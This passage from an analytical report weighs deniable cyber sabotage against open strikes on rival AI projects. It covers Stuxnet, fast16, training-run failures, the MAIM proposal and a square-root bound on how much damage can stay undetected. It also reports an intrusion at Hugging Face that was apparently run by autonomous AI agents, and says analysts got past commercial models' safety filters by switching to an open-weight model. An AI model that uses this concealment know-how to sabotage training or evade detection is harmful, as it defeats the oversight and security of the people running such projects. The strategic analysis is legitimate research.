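The cadets' explanations suggest that they were mostly weighing deterrence against the danger of a wider war. They used words related to "proportional" most often, 89 times in all. One cadet wanted to hit the insurgents because attacking their sponsor "could result in a larger conflict than we anticipated". Another worried that the United States could not prove Iran's role and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran, but few others raised that concern. Carson's claim that fear of escalation restrains victims fits these answers better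 than the idea that victims worry about their reputation for fairness.

The scenario contained no Iranian denial, so it tests the effect of deniable tools but not of denial itself. The cadets also differ from ministers, because they are more hawkish than civilians and faced no pressure from voters. The limited evidence from more senior people also points towards restraint. Kreps and Schneider report that, in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to answer it with military force. Sukin and Hedgecock cite Erik Lin-Greenberg's study of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, which found that an action's visibility affected how intense the elites judged it to be. They also cite Abramson and Baram's finding that states tend to respond to cyberattacks in ways that save face and reduce tension, even when they are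 confident of the culprit.

Public reluctance is only one reason for such restraint. *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021) asks why the United States tolerates cyberattacks. Sukin and Hedgecock cite it for the idea that people hesitate when they don't understand how an operation worked. That hesitation is unrelated to the attacker's silence and would probably fade with experience.

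### When hiding behind others stops paying

The political scientist Justin Canfil argued in 2022 that using proxies for deniability in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. A proxy shields its sponsor only as long as the victim treats the two as separate. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration announced that it would hold states responsible for groups operating in their territory. In January 2020, after Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces, the United States went beyond the militias and killed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general.

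According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Scott Williamson found in survey experiments that people blame a state less when it acts through a proxy, but want forceful retaliation against the proxy just as much as they would against the state. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that crises involving proxies are more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first move is non-violent. A sponsor may therefore avoid some of the blame but still face a growing conflict, and it may run out of groups willing to take the punishment.

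Governments have also become more willing to name attackers publicly. In the invented example, publicly naming the attacker moves the victim from the left-hand column of the table to the right, where its leaders lose support if they do nothing. A 2025 essay in E-International Relations argues that better attribution has significantly strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia's mixture of military, cyber and other covert pressure. Independent media and civil society have helped with attribution. Tacit collusion is difficult to maintain when others, including volunteers with satellite photographs, can reveal what happened.

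But naming the attacker doesn't oblige a government to do much. After the SolarWinds hack, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo identified Russia as the source, while President Trump said that everything was "under control". The poll found that most of the public did not want to attack Russia. The same E-International Relations essay says that the Kremlin has adapted to better attribution with physical operations that others can identify but that it does not acknowledge. This approach makes sense if NATO governments find it easier to leave an act unanswered when nobody admits to it, even when they know who did it.

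Holding back may become harder as attacks accumulate. Leaders have an excuse to wait after a single unexplained fire, but after ten, waiting looks weak and deterring the next one matters more. Sukin and Hedgecock note that a victim who backs down may signal that the attacker can act freely below a certain threshold, while striking the proxy barely changes the sponsor's incentives. The victim may then decide that only escalation will deter further attacks.

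### The cost of not signing the work

Staying silent also makes it harder for an attacker to use sabotage as a threat or a demand, because the victim must know what the attacker wants and believe that giving way would stop the attacks. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks can weaken an adversary but "often do little on their own to deter or coerce". Israel could stay silent in 2007 because it wanted the reactor destroyed and needed no decision from Syria. If it had wanted to pressure Syria into abandoning the reactor, an anonymous explosion at another site would have communicated that demand very poorly.

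A rival that threatens another attack unless its demand is met has to admit the first attack for the threat to work, but admitting it isn't enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another attack would do the victim 10 units of harm and meeting the demand would do it 7. If the victim is 60 percent sure that the rival carried out the first attack, giving in would prevent at most 6 units of expected harm, so it refuses. If the rival admits the attack and the victim believes it, giving in could prevent all 10, and the victim may comply. But the victim also has to believe that the rival will then stop. If it thinks the chance of that is only 65 percent, the expected harm prevented falls to 6.5 units and it refuses again.

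An attacker can admit responsibility to the victim without telling anyone else. Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue that states are most likely to claim a cyber operation when they want to coerce an opponent, and that they tend to do so privately. Keeping the claim private lets the victim's leaders give way, or do nothing, without public humiliation. But it also removes any doubt about whom to retaliate against, which is a serious drawback for the attacker if the victim was holding back because of that doubt rather than public opinion.

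Poznansky and Perkoski find that political hacking groups tend to claim attacks openly, to show off their abilities, influence opinion and attract recruits. A group with no territory or trade to lose risks less from the publicity than a state does. But non-state groups sometimes deny an attack, for example when it looks bad politically or strains relations with a sponsor.

*Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) argues that secret action can send a message. Declassified records on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan showed that adversaries and local allies noticed covert military aid and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve. The aid was convincing because it used up resources, risked a response from the other side and could have caused trouble at home if exposed. Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, a summary of Cormac and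 Aldrich's work, likewise describes leaders using ambiguity to show resolve as well as to avoid escalation.

However, those interventions lasted for years, and each superpower already knew what the other wanted. A steady flow of weapons to one side of a civil war is also much easier to interpret than a computer failure. A victim who blames the failure on faulty parts learns nothing about anyone's resolve. Demonstrating the cyberweapon would not help much, because the other side could then repair the flaw it exploits.

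How much an attacker loses by staying silent therefore depends on its goal. A firm that wants a competitor to finish second doesn't need to make demands, and it is better off if the competitor never discovers the sabotage. A state that wants a rival to abandon a project has to make its demand understood. This applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal for states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat must be clear enough for the rival's leaders to connect it with their project, but discreet enough that they can back down without their public noticing.

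## How much damage can a saboteur do while staying hidden?

A saboteur who makes no demands can stay hidden for as long as the damage looks like ordinary bad luck, but this limits how much damage they can do. A rival may not investigate if one experiment a month is spoiled, but it will if its laboratory is wrecked overnight.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that hackers face the same trade-offs as spies who infiltrate a factory. Both secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that someone else designed and can repair. They want to work fast, cause intense effects and keep control of what happens, but improving one tends to worsen the other two. Intensity includes both the harm to each target and the number of targets.

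An attacker in a hurry learns less about the system and so makes more mistakes. A more intense attack needs access to more systems, and each one is another chance for someone to notice. Careful preparation lowers both risks but can take years, during which the victim may find the attacker or change the system. Discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can delete the malicious code and repair the flaw.

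Maschmeyer tested the argument on five disruptive operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. Four of them show how varied the results were:

| Target | Time from start to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Hackers missed a security measure, and officials undid the disruption within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Early discovery, and the disruption lasted less than 6 hours |
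| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Only part of the intended effect, lasting less than 75 minutes |
| Many organisations, 2017 ("NotPetya") | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data on a very large scale, with unintended damage elsewhere |

The fast operations went wrong much as the theory predicts. But the slowest one also achieved little, so working slowly doesn't guarantee control. The hackers also needed secrecy only until the power went out, whereas a saboteur who wants to slow a rival for years has to stay hidden the whole time.

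Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, replies that secrecy is a fourth quantity that attackers can trade against the three in the trilemma. Some hackers maximise it, while others give it up for speed and reach. He also objects that judging operations one at a time misses the cumulative effect of many small ones. He adds that a single attack can reach thousands of organisations through software they share.

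In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argues that hackers need secrecy at least until their attack takes effect. A bomb, by contrast, is just as destructive when the victim knows it is coming. Maschmeyer accepts that cyberattacks can reach a vast number of targets, but thinks that attackers lose control as the number grows.

Healey's point about cumulative effects matters more for hidden sabotage, because a saboteur might keep every act too small to notice and rely on their combined effect. Maschmeyer (2023) himself concludes in *A new and better quiet option?* that slow erosion is the only subversion strategy that cyber operations can carry out. The question is then how much damage small acts can do in total before that total gives the saboteur away.

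### A square-root bound

The following bound is an original calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a project normally completes one month's planned work each month, but luck makes its monthly progress vary with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 10 percent of a month's work, progress falls within 10 percent of the plan in about two months out of three. The victim knows the normal pace and investigates if total progress falls more than two standard deviations short of what that pace predicts.

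Good and bad months partly cancel out, so if each month's luck is independent, the standard deviation of the total over n months is only σ√n. The most damage that can stay hidden is therefore about

D = 2σ√n

With σ at 10 percent, a saboteur can destroy about 0.7 of a month's work over one year, or one month's work over two years, while staying hidden. Quadrupling the time only doubles this limit, so a patient saboteur has to do less damage per month as time goes on. Someone who destroys 10 percent of each month's work reaches the limit after 4 months, and someone who destroys 5 percent reaches it after 16.

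A saboteur can use the whole allowance safely only by seeing how lucky the project has been and adjusting the damage to match. A saboteur who inflicts the full amount without knowing this has an even chance of starting an investigation, because any bad luck pushes the total over the limit. Halving the damage cuts that chance to 16 percent.

The victim can reduce the damage a saboteur can hide by investigating smaller shortfalls, but will then investigate more false alarms. If the threshold for investigating is a shortfall of two standard deviations, a project that nobody has sabotaged triggers a false alarm in about one review out of 44. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation halves the damage a saboteur can hide, but raises the false alarm rate to about one review out of six.

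A delay of less than a month can decide a close race. Suppose two equally good projects have the same σ, and the one that has done more work by a fixed date wins. Sabotage at the full bound raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50 to 92 percent, and half as much raises it to 76 percent. These figures are the same for any σ and n, because the bound grows at the same rate as the typical gap between the projects due to luck.

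Hidden sabotage is most useful to a rival who is already close, so a clear lead is much safer. After two years with σ at 10 percent, a project that expects to be one month behind has a 7 percent chance of winning, and the full amount of hidden sabotage raises this to 49 percent. If the project expects to be three months behind, its chance is only about 0.2 percent even with the same sabotage.

### What loosens or tightens the bound

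The formula assumes that the victim knows how fast the project should go. Nobody knows this for a new kind of project. If the estimate of the normal pace is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of τ, the bound becomes

D = 2√(nσ² + n²τ²)

The second term grows much faster than the first, because an estimate that is too optimistic by 20 percent is wrong by the same amount every month. The victim can't tell a sabotaged project from one that was always going to be slower than hoped.

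| Period | Known pace, σ = 10% | Uncertain pace, τ = 20% | Known pace, with an independent measure that halves σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.35 months of work | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 4.8 | 0.35 |
| 2 years | 0.98 | 9.6 | 0.49 |

Experience usually reduces this uncertainty because a team learns how fast it works. But if the sabotage began on the first day, the team mistakes the sabotaged pace for its normal one.

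Persistent bad luck also raises the bound. If one poor design choice slows work equally every month, good and bad months no longer cancel out, and with σ at 10 percent, the bound rises to 2.4 months of work a year. Rare, serious accidents raise it too. A project that loses a whole month to an accident about once a year has a σ of about 29 percent from that cause alone, so a saboteur could hide two months of damage a year.

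Independent checks reduce the damage a saboteur can do while staying hidden. A team can repeat some of its work on separate equipment, or compare its progress with that of a sister project facing the same difficulties. Either may help the team explain some of the variation in its progress, leaving less unexplained variation that could hide sabotage.

The victim can also look for the sabotage without waiting for a shortfall. If a routine inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, the saboteur has a 28 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and an 8 percent chance of staying hidden for two. Inspections therefore make frequent small acts riskier than the square-root bound implies, even if the total damage is tiny.

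### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it.

The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have limited the damage on purpose. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis of the code, concludes that the earliest known version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the software stressed the machines so that they would wear out early, while the control room displays continued to look normal. That version was apparently active by late 2007 (Institute for Science and International Security, *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5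 rev. 1*, 2013).

A 2009 version of Stuxnet was simpler, spread by itself and was much less stealthy. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Stuxnet went undetected for three years and was discovered after it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. This fits Maschmeyer's argument that wider access makes discovery more likely. Langner suspects that by then the attackers no longer cared much whether anyone found it.

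*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of its peak of 8,692. Up to 10 percent of its centrifuges broke each year anyway, so Iran lost more machines in a few months than it normally would in a year.

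Damage on this scale was well beyond what chance would normally cause. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 217 in three months. If each machine failed independently, a loss of more than about 250 would be suspicious. Iran noticed the breakages, but Aanonsen reports that the managers at Natanz blamed them on human error. Even Albright and colleagues considered whether a badly made batch of centrifuges could explain them.

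The square-root bound therefore limits only the damage that a victim overlooks. A victim who investigates and settles on the wrong explanation can suffer far more. Stuxnet stayed hidden because Iran, which had noticed the damage, failed to recognise it as deliberate.

Iran would also have learned little from the plant's output, because the plant was growing and had never worked properly, so nobody knew what normal output should be. Its production of enriched uranium rose significantly in the months when the centrifuges were breaking, although it stayed far below what the machines' designers had intended. Langner estimates that the centrifuges worked at best half as well as they could have.

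Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports Langner's estimate that it set Iran back by more than two years. He thinks even destroying every working centrifuge at once would have caused a shorter delay. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown in enrichment. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) finds the evidence of any impact inconclusive and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran overall.

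Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, but we can't tell from these figures how fast the stockpile would have grown without it. Losing the 1,000 broken centrifuges, out of 8,692, for a whole year would reduce output by about 1.4 months of full production, and Iran replaced them sooner than that. Most of a two-year delay would have to come from effects that are harder to measure, such as engineers running the plant cautiously or searching for faults that didn't exist.

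Stuxnet's discovery probably didn't end the harm it caused. Albright told CBS News that the discovery "hit their confidence" and would make the Iranians feel more vulnerable. Zetter's Countdown to Zero Day reports that engineers came to distrust their computers and equipment. A saboteur who wants to cause delay may therefore lose less from discovery than Maschmeyer's account implies, as long as the victim can't or won't retaliate.

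### fast16 and the wrong answers

Another program from the same period stayed hidden much longer. In *fast16* (2026), SentinelOne, which uncovered the program, describes malicious software from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision calculations. It spread through a site's network so that other computers would give the same wrong answers. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in 2017, but almost none of the scanners there recognised it as malicious.

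SentinelOne could not establish exactly what the software was for. The security company Symantec then found that it interfered with simulations of nuclear explosions by making successful tests look like failures, according to Zetter Zero Day. Albright thinks the evidence points to Iran's nuclear weapons work, although he can't rule out other countries such as North Korea.

Albright also thinks that engineers would have seen nothing unusual if the software lowered the correct values by only 1 to 5 percent. An error this small can still waste months of work. If a design barely reaches the value it needs, a 3 percent error can make it look like a failure, and the engineers may then try to fix a design that already works.

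A team in this position would notice that it was making no progress but would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Iran's weapons programme already had design problems and gaps in its scientific knowledge, so repeated failure would not have been surprising. The project was also new, so nobody had a reliable norm to judge it against.

The attackers seem to have added support for different versions of one simulation program over time, but not in the order they were released. The Symantec researchers suspect that the engineers blamed the program and kept switching to older or newer versions, and that the attackers then added support for those versions. If so, the engineers had noticed a problem and were testing a sensible explanation for it.

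According to SentinelOne, repeating the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the errors. But a second computer on the same network could have been infected too, and its matching answer would have made the engineers more confident in a false result. A check is useful only if it runs on a system without the weakness that let the saboteur in.

Nobody has shown whether the software delayed anything or whether its victims ever found it. SentinelOne warns that corrupted calculations could contribute to catastrophic physical damage, while Albright strongly doubts that the false results would have reached real equipment. Zetter Zero Day disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, because Stuxnet was already in development in 2005. Still, fast16 shows that a program of this kind can escape public recognition for about two decades.

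### Failures in AI training

Large AI training runs break down often, so sabotage might seem easy to hide among ordinary failures. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 processors, about one every three hours, and traces about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An earlier Meta model, described in the 2022 paper *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 processors. However, the 2025 paper *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a three-month run on 9,600 processors that spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

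Frequent failures hide less sabotage than their number suggests. If Meta's 419 interruptions were independent, their standard deviation would be about 20, so a saboteur could add about 41, or two standard deviations, before the total looked suspicious. The Llama 3 run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, so the average interruption lasted less than 20 minutes. At that length, 41 more would have taken up less than 13 hours of the 54 days. Longer interruptions would do more damage, but they would stand out.

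Errors that don't stop the run are harder to spot. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong result without reporting a fault. If the run continues after such an error, no interruption is recorded, and the model may turn out slightly worse. Developers can use smaller runs to predict roughly how well a model should perform, but the prediction is less reliable when they are also trying a new method.

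The only publicly known case of alleged sabotage in this setting involves a ByteDance intern, whom the company accuses of tampering with code in June and July 2024. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes a company statement that the target was a research project in its commercial technology team. TechNode reports that ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company dismissed rumours of damage worth millions of dollars and involving thousands of processors.

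Its lawsuit, in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, seeks 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that suing an intern, and for so much money, is unusual in China. No judgment appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven.

The ByteDance case is a weak test of the bound. Over two months, with σ at 10 percent, hidden damage could amount to about 0.28 of a month's work, or eight or nine days. The company has not published how much time the project lost or what first made its staff suspicious. It also had reasons to play down the damage in public and to put a high value on it in court, so neither account is neutral.

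An insider knows which failures colleagues expect and how they will explain them, and so can more easily disguise the damage as bad luck. But only a few people can change a project's code, and the system may record who did. Once colleagues suspect sabotage, an insider is therefore much easier to trace than a hacker abroad.

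## Is deniable cyber disruption of an AI project more tempting than an open strike?

Deniable cyber disruption is usually more tempting than an open strike for a state that is at peace with its rival and would settle for a short delay, because a deniable attack risks much less. It is not more tempting for a state that wants a long delay badly enough to accept retaliation, or for one that is already at war and has little more to lose by striking openly. Deniability is also a problem for a state that wants its rival to give in to a demand, since the rival must know who is making it.

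### Where deniability enters the MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). If every power expects this of the others, none can safely make a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

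"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks that begins with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), quietly degrading a training run and making chips fail more often. Above that are overt cyberattacks, for example on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. A cyberattack is therefore not always deniable. A power plant shutdown is obvious, even if finding out who caused it takes longer than it would after a missile strike.

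Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects suit covert sabotage because training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so a disappointing result need not look suspicious. They say some attacks also leave few signs of intrusion and could do severe damage "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They want states to develop more such cyberattacks to avoid physical strikes, which they consider probably unnecessary.

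But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. This is hard to combine with secrecy. A government could publicly threaten certain projects and still hide each attack, but a developer with a disappointing model would not know whether it had been sabotaged for crossing a line or had made a mistake in its code.

### Does the threat work without attribution?

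Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits, and a swarm of AI agents might have no clear operator to punish. They also argue that a victim could deter sabotage. Because the United States has threatened a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, China might choose to risk American dominance rather than attempt sabotage.

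These objections conflict. A nuclear threat deters a saboteur only if the saboteur expects to be identified. If AI makes attacks untraceable, states have less reason to fear retaliation, so their threats of covert sabotage become more believable. If attacks are easy to trace, a state that threatens sabotage has to be willing to face retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. States would sabotage a project because it threatened them, not in response to an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer whoever the saboteur might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 40, has a 60 percent chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds, so the developer expects to gain 20. If sabotage from any source would cut the chance of success to 30 percent, the developer expects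 to lose 10 and has no reason to start.

However, the developer does need to know which projects will attract sabotage. If its safe projects fail for no apparent reason as often as its dangerous ones, it gains nothing by choosing the safe ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states could use escalating attacks to "communicate rising discomfort", but unsigned attacks are a poor way to do that.

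Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, raise a further difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that stops its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may decide to carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. In the example, if successful sabotage would destroy the project completely, the developer should still go ahead as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below a third. If the project's success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should go ahead unless that chance were above 93 percent.

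The RAND objection is most serious for deniable sabotage, because a hidden attacker can't add penalties in its own name, such as sanctions or strikes on other targets, without giving itself away, as an open attacker can. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined developer. The developer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

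Covert sabotage might not achieve even that much, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay, which represents only its author's views, argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would probably notice interference long before the end. They could then return to the last good copy of the model.

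How much a saved copy of the model limits the damage depends on how soon the team notices the error. A team that tests its model and saves a copy every week loses about a week of work if the next test reveals the error, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If the error shows up only at the end of a three-month run, the team may lose all three months. A team may also restore an old copy without realising that anyone interfered, leaving the saboteur free to try again.

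The same essay gives some direct evidence about temptation from two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly, and the author had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes stop AI development. Players in an exercise risk nothing, and the author admits the sample is small, so this is only a hint of what governments would do.

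### How long would an open strike delay a rival?

A physical strike destroys the computing power a country has today, but a country that is building quickly will soon have much more. Suppose its stock of computing power doubles every year, and a strike destroys 90 percent of the stock without touching the factories that supply new chips. The country then needs about 18 months instead of 12 to reach twice its original stock, and about 38 months instead of 36 to reach eight times that stock. The delay is about six months for a project that is nearly ready, but only about two months for one that is still years away.

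A more detailed simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing power supports the same conclusion. It starts from the effective computing power a developer would need to reach a given level of AI, counting better software as well as more hardware. It then removes part of a country's hardware and measures how much later the country reaches that level. It assumes that the country keeps paying for new data centres, although strikes might frighten investors away.

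In the simulation, destroying between 50 and 90 percent of the victim's computing power has little effect. Destroying the chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker strikes before the victim has installed most of the chips it needs. Strikes on both stay effective for longer, and continuing to destroy new data centres as they open works best. But no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The victim can nearly cancel the effect of a single attack on both data centres and factories by giving its leading developer nine-tenths of its surviving computing power.

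A long delay requires hitting several dozen sites, and no government could plausibly deny bombing that many in the United States or China. A government might be able to deny hitting one or two, but the delay would be much shorter. The simulation covers only the destruction of hardware, so it can't be used to estimate what a covert attack on a training run would achieve.

### A comparison of the two attacks

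The following comparison is original to this report and uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice between the two attacks. Let v be the value to the attacker of delaying its rival by one month, measured in the same units as the harm from retaliation.

| | Covert cyberattack | Open strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 80% |
| Delay if it succeeds | 2 months | 9 months |
| Chance of retaliation | 20% | 95% |
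| Harm from retaliation | 3 | 12 |
| Outlay | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected payoff | v − 0.8 | 7.2v − 12.4 |

The covert payoff is 0.5 × 2v for the delay, minus 0.2 × 3 for retaliation and minus 0.2 for the outlay. The other column works the same way.

If v, the value a state places on a month's delay, is below 0.8, neither attack is worthwhile. Between 0.8 and about 1.87, a covert attack is best, and above that, an open strike is best. At a value of 1, the state expects to gain 0.2 from a covert attack and lose 5.2 from a strike. At a value of 3, it expects to gain 2.2 from a covert attack and 9.2 from a strike. Since delay matters more near the end of a close race, the same state could move from doing nothing to covert sabotage and then to an open strike, even if its character and leaders stay the same.

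If the victim gets better at attribution and the covert attacker's risk of retaliation rises from 20 to 50 percent, the covert payoff falls to v − 1.7. The covert attack is then best only if v is between 1.70 and about 1.73, and the strike is best at higher values.

| Value of a month's delay, v | Best choice with a 20% covert risk | Best choice with a 50% covert risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No attack | No attack |
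| 1.0 | Covert attack | No attack |
| 1.5 | Covert attack | No attack |
| 1.8 | Covert attack | Open strike |
| 2.5 | Open strike | Open strike |

Better attribution therefore deters most covert attackers but leads a few to strike openly instead. It lowers the point at which attackers switch to a strike only from 1.87 to 1.73, and even perfect attribution can't lower it below 1.72, because a strike isn't worthwhile below that value.

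Even a small shift from covert attacks to open strikes can matter, because a strike does so much more damage. Suppose many potential attackers have values of v spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.87. With the lower risk, all of them attack covertly, and each delays the victim by an average of one month. With the higher risk, about 84 percent do nothing, 2 percent still attack covertly, and 14 percent strike openly, with each strike causing an average delay of 7.2 months. The average delay per potential attacker is still one month, but the average harm from retaliation rises from 0.6 to about 1.6. Better attribution looks much more useful if most rivals place a lower value on delay, because it stops attacks by those with v below 1.70.

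The push toward open strikes also depends on the attacker having to choose between a strike and covert sabotage. In the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state tries covert sabotage first and escalates if that fails. If the two attacks don't interfere with each other and their delays add up, the state should strike whenever v is above 1.72, however risky covert sabotage is. Better attribution then removes covert attacks without encouraging strikes. The attacker is more likely to have to choose when a strike would destroy the same computers that the covert attack was slowing down.

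### What would change the choice

The numbers are invented, so the table below shows which of them affect the result. Each row changes one feature of the original comparison.

| Change | Covert attack best for v | Open strike best for v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 to 1.87 | Above 1.87 |
| A successful covert attack causes a delay of 0.7 months | Never | Above 1.72 |
| A successful covert attack causes a delay of 4.8 months | 0.33 to 2.42 | Above 2.42 |
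| A successful strike causes a delay of 3 months | 0.8 to 8.3 | Above 8.3 |
| Retaliation for a strike costs 50 | 0.8 to 7.7 | Above 7.7 |
| Retaliation for a strike costs only 2, because the two sides are already at war | Never | Above 0.40 |
| The victim recovers twice as fast from either attack | 1.6 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

Under the square-root bound, the longest delay that a saboteur could hide for a year is 0.7 months in a project whose normal pace is well known and 4.8 months in one whose pace is very uncertain. Deniable sabotage is a poor choice against a routine project but a much better one against a new kind. A frontier training run that combines familiar methods with new ones has elements of both.

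Between nuclear powers, the harm from retaliation could be far more than 50, since an attack on the other's territory might start a nuclear war. Deniable disruption is most tempting in such a rivalry because an open strike is so frightening. Only an extremely valuable delay would justify a strike, although leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to end their rule might value a delay that highly.

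Faster recovery doubles both thresholds, so it discourages covert sabotage without making a strike more attractive, whereas better attribution can't do both. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. Spare computing power and copies of a model in several places would protect a developer even if it never learned who had attacked it.

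The comparison also leaves out physical attacks that nobody admits to, such as setting fire to a substation or bombing a reactor and staying silent, as Israel did in Syria. Suppose such an attack has a 60 percent chance of causing a nine-month delay, a 50 percent risk of retaliation that causes a loss of 12, and an outlay of 1. Its payoff is 5.4v − 7, which makes it the best of the three options when v is between about 1.4 and 3. A state that greatly values deniability may therefore still prefer a physical attack to a cyber one.

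### Who would the victim suspect?

The more rivals a victim has, the less it can learn from motive alone. If k suspects are equally plausible, each has a 1/k chance of being guilty. Suppose the victim then finds a clue that is L times as likely to appear if one particular suspect is guilty as if any other suspect is. The probability that this suspect is guilty then rises to L/(L + k − 1).

| Equally plausible suspects | Belief in each one's guilt from motive alone | Strength of clue needed to be 80% sure, L |
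|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | None |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 16 |
| 10 | 10% | 36 |

The first row assumes that the victim has already ruled out an accident. If a breakdown has a 30 percent chance of being sabotage, the victim is only 30 percent sure of its single suspect. To be 80 percent sure, it needs evidence about nine times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident. A saboteur who is the victim's only rival therefore has to hide that an attack took place, while one of ten plausible suspects only has to hide its identity.

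Countries outside the apparent US-China race to superintelligence also have a motive to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, because everyone would suffer if the developer lost control. They also think states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might act out of desperation. The number of suspects could therefore grow as a project became more threatening.

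A state that follows the MAIM proposal may lose some of the deniability that makes covert sabotage attractive. If it has announced that it will sabotage certain projects, and one of them then fails in an odd way, the victim will suspect that state first. In Baliga and colleagues' model, this would also make it safer for other states to attack, since the victim would blame them less.

### An attack without a rival behind it

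In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company recognised the intrusion as deliberate but couldn't say who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an AI-assisted monitoring system detected the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the whole operation, but it didn't know which model they used.

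Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked this because the requests contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

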